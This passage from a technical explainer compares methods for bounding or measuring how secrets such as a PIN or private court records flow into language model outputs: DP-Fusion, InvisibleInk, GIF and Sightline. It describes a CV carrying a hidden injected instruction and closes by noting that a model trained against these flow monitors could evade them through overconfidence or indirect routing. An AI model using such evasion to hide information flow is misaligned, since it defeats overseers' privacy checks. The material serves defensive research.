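The limit has less effect on a faint leak. For example, assume that the assistant that never includes its PIN in random lists would draw evenly from all 100 numbers if the PIN were blanked out. If each number is one token, the two distributions are so close that λ can be about 0.62 even at the strict limit. The PIN then appears with a probability of about 0.38% instead of 1%. In 5,000 numbers, it would appear about 19 times and every other number about 50 times, so a patient observer could still identify it.

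This doesn't contradict the guarantee, because the privacy budget grows with the length of the output. Let the limit be 2β and the number of tokens *T*. For a single group, the guarantee is differential privacy with

ε = 4β*T* + log(1/δ).

With the strict limit of 0.01, each token adds 0.02 to ε. Thareja and colleagues set δ to 0.001, which makes the last term 6.9. This term comes from converting one measure of privacy into another, so it doesn't represent a leak, but it alone allows a thousandfold ratio between probabilities. After 900 tokens, ε is about 25, far above the 0.1 that Gilbert and McMillan suggest. In the tests, which used several groups, ε ranged from about 16 to 66. At these lengths, the formal guarantee alone rules out very little.

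### What the mixing costs

DP-Fusion looks more encouraging when tested with attacks. Thareja and colleagues tested it on 100 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, in which people had marked the private details by hand. An attacker who knew the model and the rest of the document tried to pick the hidden details from five candidates. The table shows the success rate of the strongest type of attack. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts the original text when given each version as input, and 1 would be perfect.

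| Version of the document used | Perplexity | Attacker's success |
|---|---|---|
| Full document, with a request to protect privacy | 1.03 | 62.7% |
| Private details blanked out | 1.46 | 27.7% |
| DP-Fusion, limit 0.01 | 1.459 | 26.0% |
| DP-Fusion, limit 0.10 | 1.426 | 29.3% |

DP-Fusion protected the details about as well as blanking them out, but the resulting text was only slightly better. At the looser limit, it closed only about 8% of the perplexity gap between the blanked and full documents. A judge model that compared pairs of rewritten documents chose this version over the blanked one 56% of the time. Earlier differential privacy methods did much worse, and the best had a perplexity of 8.44 at a similar level of protection.

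The guarantee covers only the tagged tokens. Standard tagging software missed 3.9% of the private details in these cases, and a detail can also be inferred from untagged text. In one example, the version written from the blanked document still mentioned Denmark, the country involved in the case. Thareja and colleagues also assume that revealing one group gives no information about another, which is doubtful for real records, where a name may suggest a nationality and a date of birth gives an age. For each token it generates, their method must run the model once for each group and once for the public copy.

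*InvisibleInk* (Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta, 2025) addresses the related problem of writing new text that resembles a collection of private documents. The model scores each possible next token without any private document, which gives the public scores, then again with each document in turn. The software caps how much each document can raise or lower a score, averages these changes and adds them to the public scores. The public scores already include general knowledge of language, so that knowledge uses none of the privacy budget.

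The privacy cost is

ρ = *T* *C*² / (2*B*² *t*²),

where *C* is the cap, *B* is the number of documents, *t* is the temperature and a lower ρ means more privacy. With *C* and *t* both set to 1, a text of 100 tokens costs about 1 with seven documents but 50 with a single one. The method gets most of its privacy from averaging, so it suits a hospital with thousands of notes better than an assistant with one PIN.

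Each token takes *B* + 1 runs of the model. On medical notes with ε = 10, Vinod and colleagues reached a similarity score of about 71–74% with 8 to 16 runs, while the previous best method needed 64 to 128 runs for 70–72%. But text written without any private documents scored 68.6%, so the documents added only a few points.

### Measuring influence with derivatives

Štorek and colleagues measure how much each part of the input influenced the model's output, without changing that output. They imagine adding a little random noise to the embeddings of one passage, such as the PIN, and measure flow as the mutual information between the noise and the next token, which is how much the token would reveal about the noise.

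Computing this exactly would be impractical for a large model, so they use the model's derivatives. Let *J* describe how the model's last internal state changes when the passage's embeddings change slightly, let *W* be the matrix that turns this state into token scores, and let *p* be the list of next-token probabilities. They combine these as

*M* = *J*ᵀ *W*ᵀ (diag(*p*) − *p* *p*ᵀ) *W* *J*,

GIF = ½ log det(*I* + τ*M*),

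where *I* is the identity matrix and τ is the variance of the noise. The factor in brackets converts changes in the scores into changes in the probabilities.

They proved in Lean that this measure is "locally sound", which means that

true flow ≤ GIF + an error that shrinks faster than τ as τ approaches zero.

The bound applies to one prompt, one passage and one output position. It assumes that the model is almost linear near the original embeddings, and it doesn't specify how small the noise must be for the error to be negligible.

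Replacing one PIN with another changes the embedding by more than a little noise does. The embeddings of 42 and 17 are separate points, and a model can behave very differently at each even if its output barely changes near either one. Suppose the assistant's PIN is 42, a stranger guesses 17, and the assistant is almost certain to answer "No". A little noise in the embedding of 42 hardly affects that answer, so GIF is close to zero, even though the assistant would have answered "Yes" if the PIN had been 17.

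GIF values therefore don't measure how many bits of a secret an observer learns. In one example, a job applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000. Štorek and colleagues attribute 82 bits of flow to that instruction and 27 to the employer's own criteria. These figures depend on the chosen noise level, but they are useful for comparing the passages, and here the larger one correctly identifies the attack.

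The software also has to estimate the derivatives from random samples. On a small model, one sample per token was enough to rank the inputs almost correctly. But the estimated sizes were still off by about 36% with 64 samples, which matters more for a bound than for a ranking.

GIF was better at finding prompt injections than leaks. In tests with agents built on six open models, Štorek and colleagues measured how often GIF ranked a run that broke the rules above one that didn't, where chance is 50%. The best average results were 91% and 92% on two sets of injection attacks, but 75% on private information that browser agents disclosed. The benchmarks' labels identified the private tokens, which a real system would have to find itself.

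### Faint signals and confident answers

In another example, an agent turns a user's private notes into a public comment that contains a neighbour's name but not their address. GIF gives the address a flow of zero, which Štorek and colleagues describe as certifying that no flow occurred. Xu and colleagues proved that such a conclusion doesn't follow from a flow of zero.

One of their proofs uses a tiny model that chooses between two tokens with scores 20*u* and 0, where *u* is the input. The model almost always picks the first token at *u* = 1 and the second at *u* = −1, so if both inputs are equally likely, the output gives almost a full bit of information about *u*. Yet the derivative of the chosen token's log-probability with respect to *u* is close to zero at both inputs, with a magnitude of about 0.00000004.

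A low attention weight doesn't prove that the answer is independent of an input either. Xu and colleagues describe an attention head that gives an input about two billionths of its weight when the input has one value, and nearly all of its weight when the input has another. Someone who observed only the first run would conclude that the input didn't matter, but the other value would have changed the answer. This is the same problem as the untaken branch in CaMeL.

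Removing the input and checking whether the output changes can also miss information flow. If the PIN appears in both a memory file and an email, removing either copy may leave the output unchanged because the model can still read the other.

The proofs show that a weak signal alone can't serve as a guarantee, but they rely on constructed cases and don't show that real models often behave this way. In Qwen3-8B, Xu and colleagues found no visible influence nearly as faint as in those cases. Each of the 11,746 inputs that visibly affected an output received at least 1% of the attention from 11 or more heads.

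The problem with derivatives is worst when the model is confident. With two possible tokens, the bracketed factor in GIF is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of the first. The product is 0.25 when *p* is 50%, about 0.01 at 99% and about 0.000001 at 99.9999%. Confident answers are common. For about one in five outputs, Qwen3-8B gave more than 99% of the probability to one token.

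Xu and colleagues tested how often each method ranked an input that visibly affected the output above one that didn't, using only the most confident fifth of outputs. GIF did so 63–75% of the time, depending on the model, and their own method 91–96%. They wrote their own version of GIF for this comparison and scored it on visible effects, which its theorem doesn't cover. GIF mostly beat RTBAS, an older method based partly on attention, in the agent tests by Štorek and colleagues, but lost to it on all four models in the tests by Xu and colleagues. Which method does better evidently depends on the task, but GIF's low values for confident answers follow from its formula.

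### Removing labels at a known error rate

A faint signal can't guarantee that an output is independent of an input, so Xu and colleagues aim for a known error rate. Their tool, Sightline, runs a model once over a recorded prompt and output and measures how strongly each attention head connected the output to each input. A simple statistical model, trained on labelled examples, turns these measurements into a score for each input. If the score falls below a threshold, Sightline removes that input's label from the output.

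To set the threshold, the researchers take calls from about 1,000 families of repositories and draw from each family one input that visibly affected the output. For a 1% error rate, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score among these inputs. If a new case comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so the chance that it falls below the threshold is at most 10 in 1,001.

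At this setting, Sightline missed about 1% of the visible influences and removed 43.9–65.6% of the unnecessary labels, depending on the model. The best competing method removed 22.4–37.7%. Because unnecessary labels make up only 12–14% of the total, using Sightline on single calls like these would remove roughly 5–9% of all labels.

Xu and colleagues also replayed tool calls by an agent under attack, with the permitted error rate raised to 5%. Sightline removed half of the unnecessary labels, and a policy that blocked untrusted data stopped all 34 calls that carried out an attack. Even if those calls were typical, stopping all 34 would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 9%.

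The error rate is an average over calls like those in the sample. It can be much higher for some kinds of call, and an attacker can look for those. In a separate analysis with an overall error rate of 5%, Sightline missed 10.1% of the influences on the most confident outputs, while GIF missed 27.4%. Xu and colleagues suggest setting a separate threshold for each level of confidence, which would correct the difference between levels but not protect against attacks unlike those in the sample.

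*Sightline* also mentions NeuroTaint, which traces the meaning of data through records of an agent's past runs but gives no bound on what it misses.

### Why visible influence is the wrong test for a refusing model

Xu and colleagues count an input as reaching an output if the output "visibly reflects" it. This includes copying the input, summarizing it, or basing a decision on it. If the model refuses a request and its answer shows no use of the input, they count no flow.

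This definition works for a developer who wants to know which document a summary came from, but not for the assistant that leaves its PIN out of random lists. A judge who reads one list would mark the PIN as unused. Sightline learns from such judgments, so the better it matches them, the more reliably it will remove the secret label from the kind of reply that Fairoze and colleagues used to recover secrets. It detected all 476 cases in which a model repeated a planted value word for word, but a refusing model rarely leaks that way.

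Instead of using the judges, a developer could compare the model's output probabilities under different PINs. Almost every reply might then count as at least slightly influenced, and Sightline would remove few labels. The developer would have to decide how much influence to tolerate, as DP-Fusion's users do when they set its limit.

### What each method gives, and where training could help

The table sorts the methods by the kind of assurance they offer. "Chosen requests" are messages that an outsider designs to extract the secret.

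| Method | Type of assurance | What it applies to | Does it hold for chosen requests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret left out or fully blocked | Guarantee of independence | Every reply | Yes |
| Separate experts | Guarantee of independence | Restricted training data | Yes, if the choice of experts uses only permitted data |
| DP-Fusion and InvisibleInk | Guaranteed limit on influence | Tagged details or whole documents | Yes, but the limit loosens with each token |
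| GIF | Local bound | Small changes around one prompt | No |
| Sightline | Average error rate | Visible influence in calls like those in the sample | No |

Training could help most with DP-Fusion. The software pulls the output towards the public distribution only if the secret changes the model's predictions by more than the limit. The training penalty described earlier, applied to contexts with and without the secret, could make such changes rarer. If the assistant learned to draw its random numbers evenly whatever its PIN was, λ would be 1 and the mixing would change nothing. The developer could then set a much stricter limit without making the lists any worse.

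The guarantee would hold whether or not that training worked, because the software compares the two distributions at every token and the formula for ε uses the limit rather than the model's actual behaviour. If the model still avoided its PIN in some untested situation, the software would reduce the effect to whatever the limit allowed, which would somewhat lower the quality of the output. Training couldn't prevent this loss of quality when the reader needs the secret itself, such as when a doctor needs a summary that names the diagnosis.

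Training could also make the model better at working with placeholders or incomplete documents, so that a developer loses less by leaving secrets out. The model's output would still be independent of the secrets because they were left out, not because of the training.

Training a model to get low scores on GIF or Sightline would be risky. A model can lower its GIF score by becoming more confident, even if its answer still depends entirely on the secret. If the training penalized direct attention to the PIN, the model could pass the information through intermediate words instead. For Sightline, a developer would at least have to collect new labelled examples and reset the threshold after training, because the old error rate applies to the model as it was before training.
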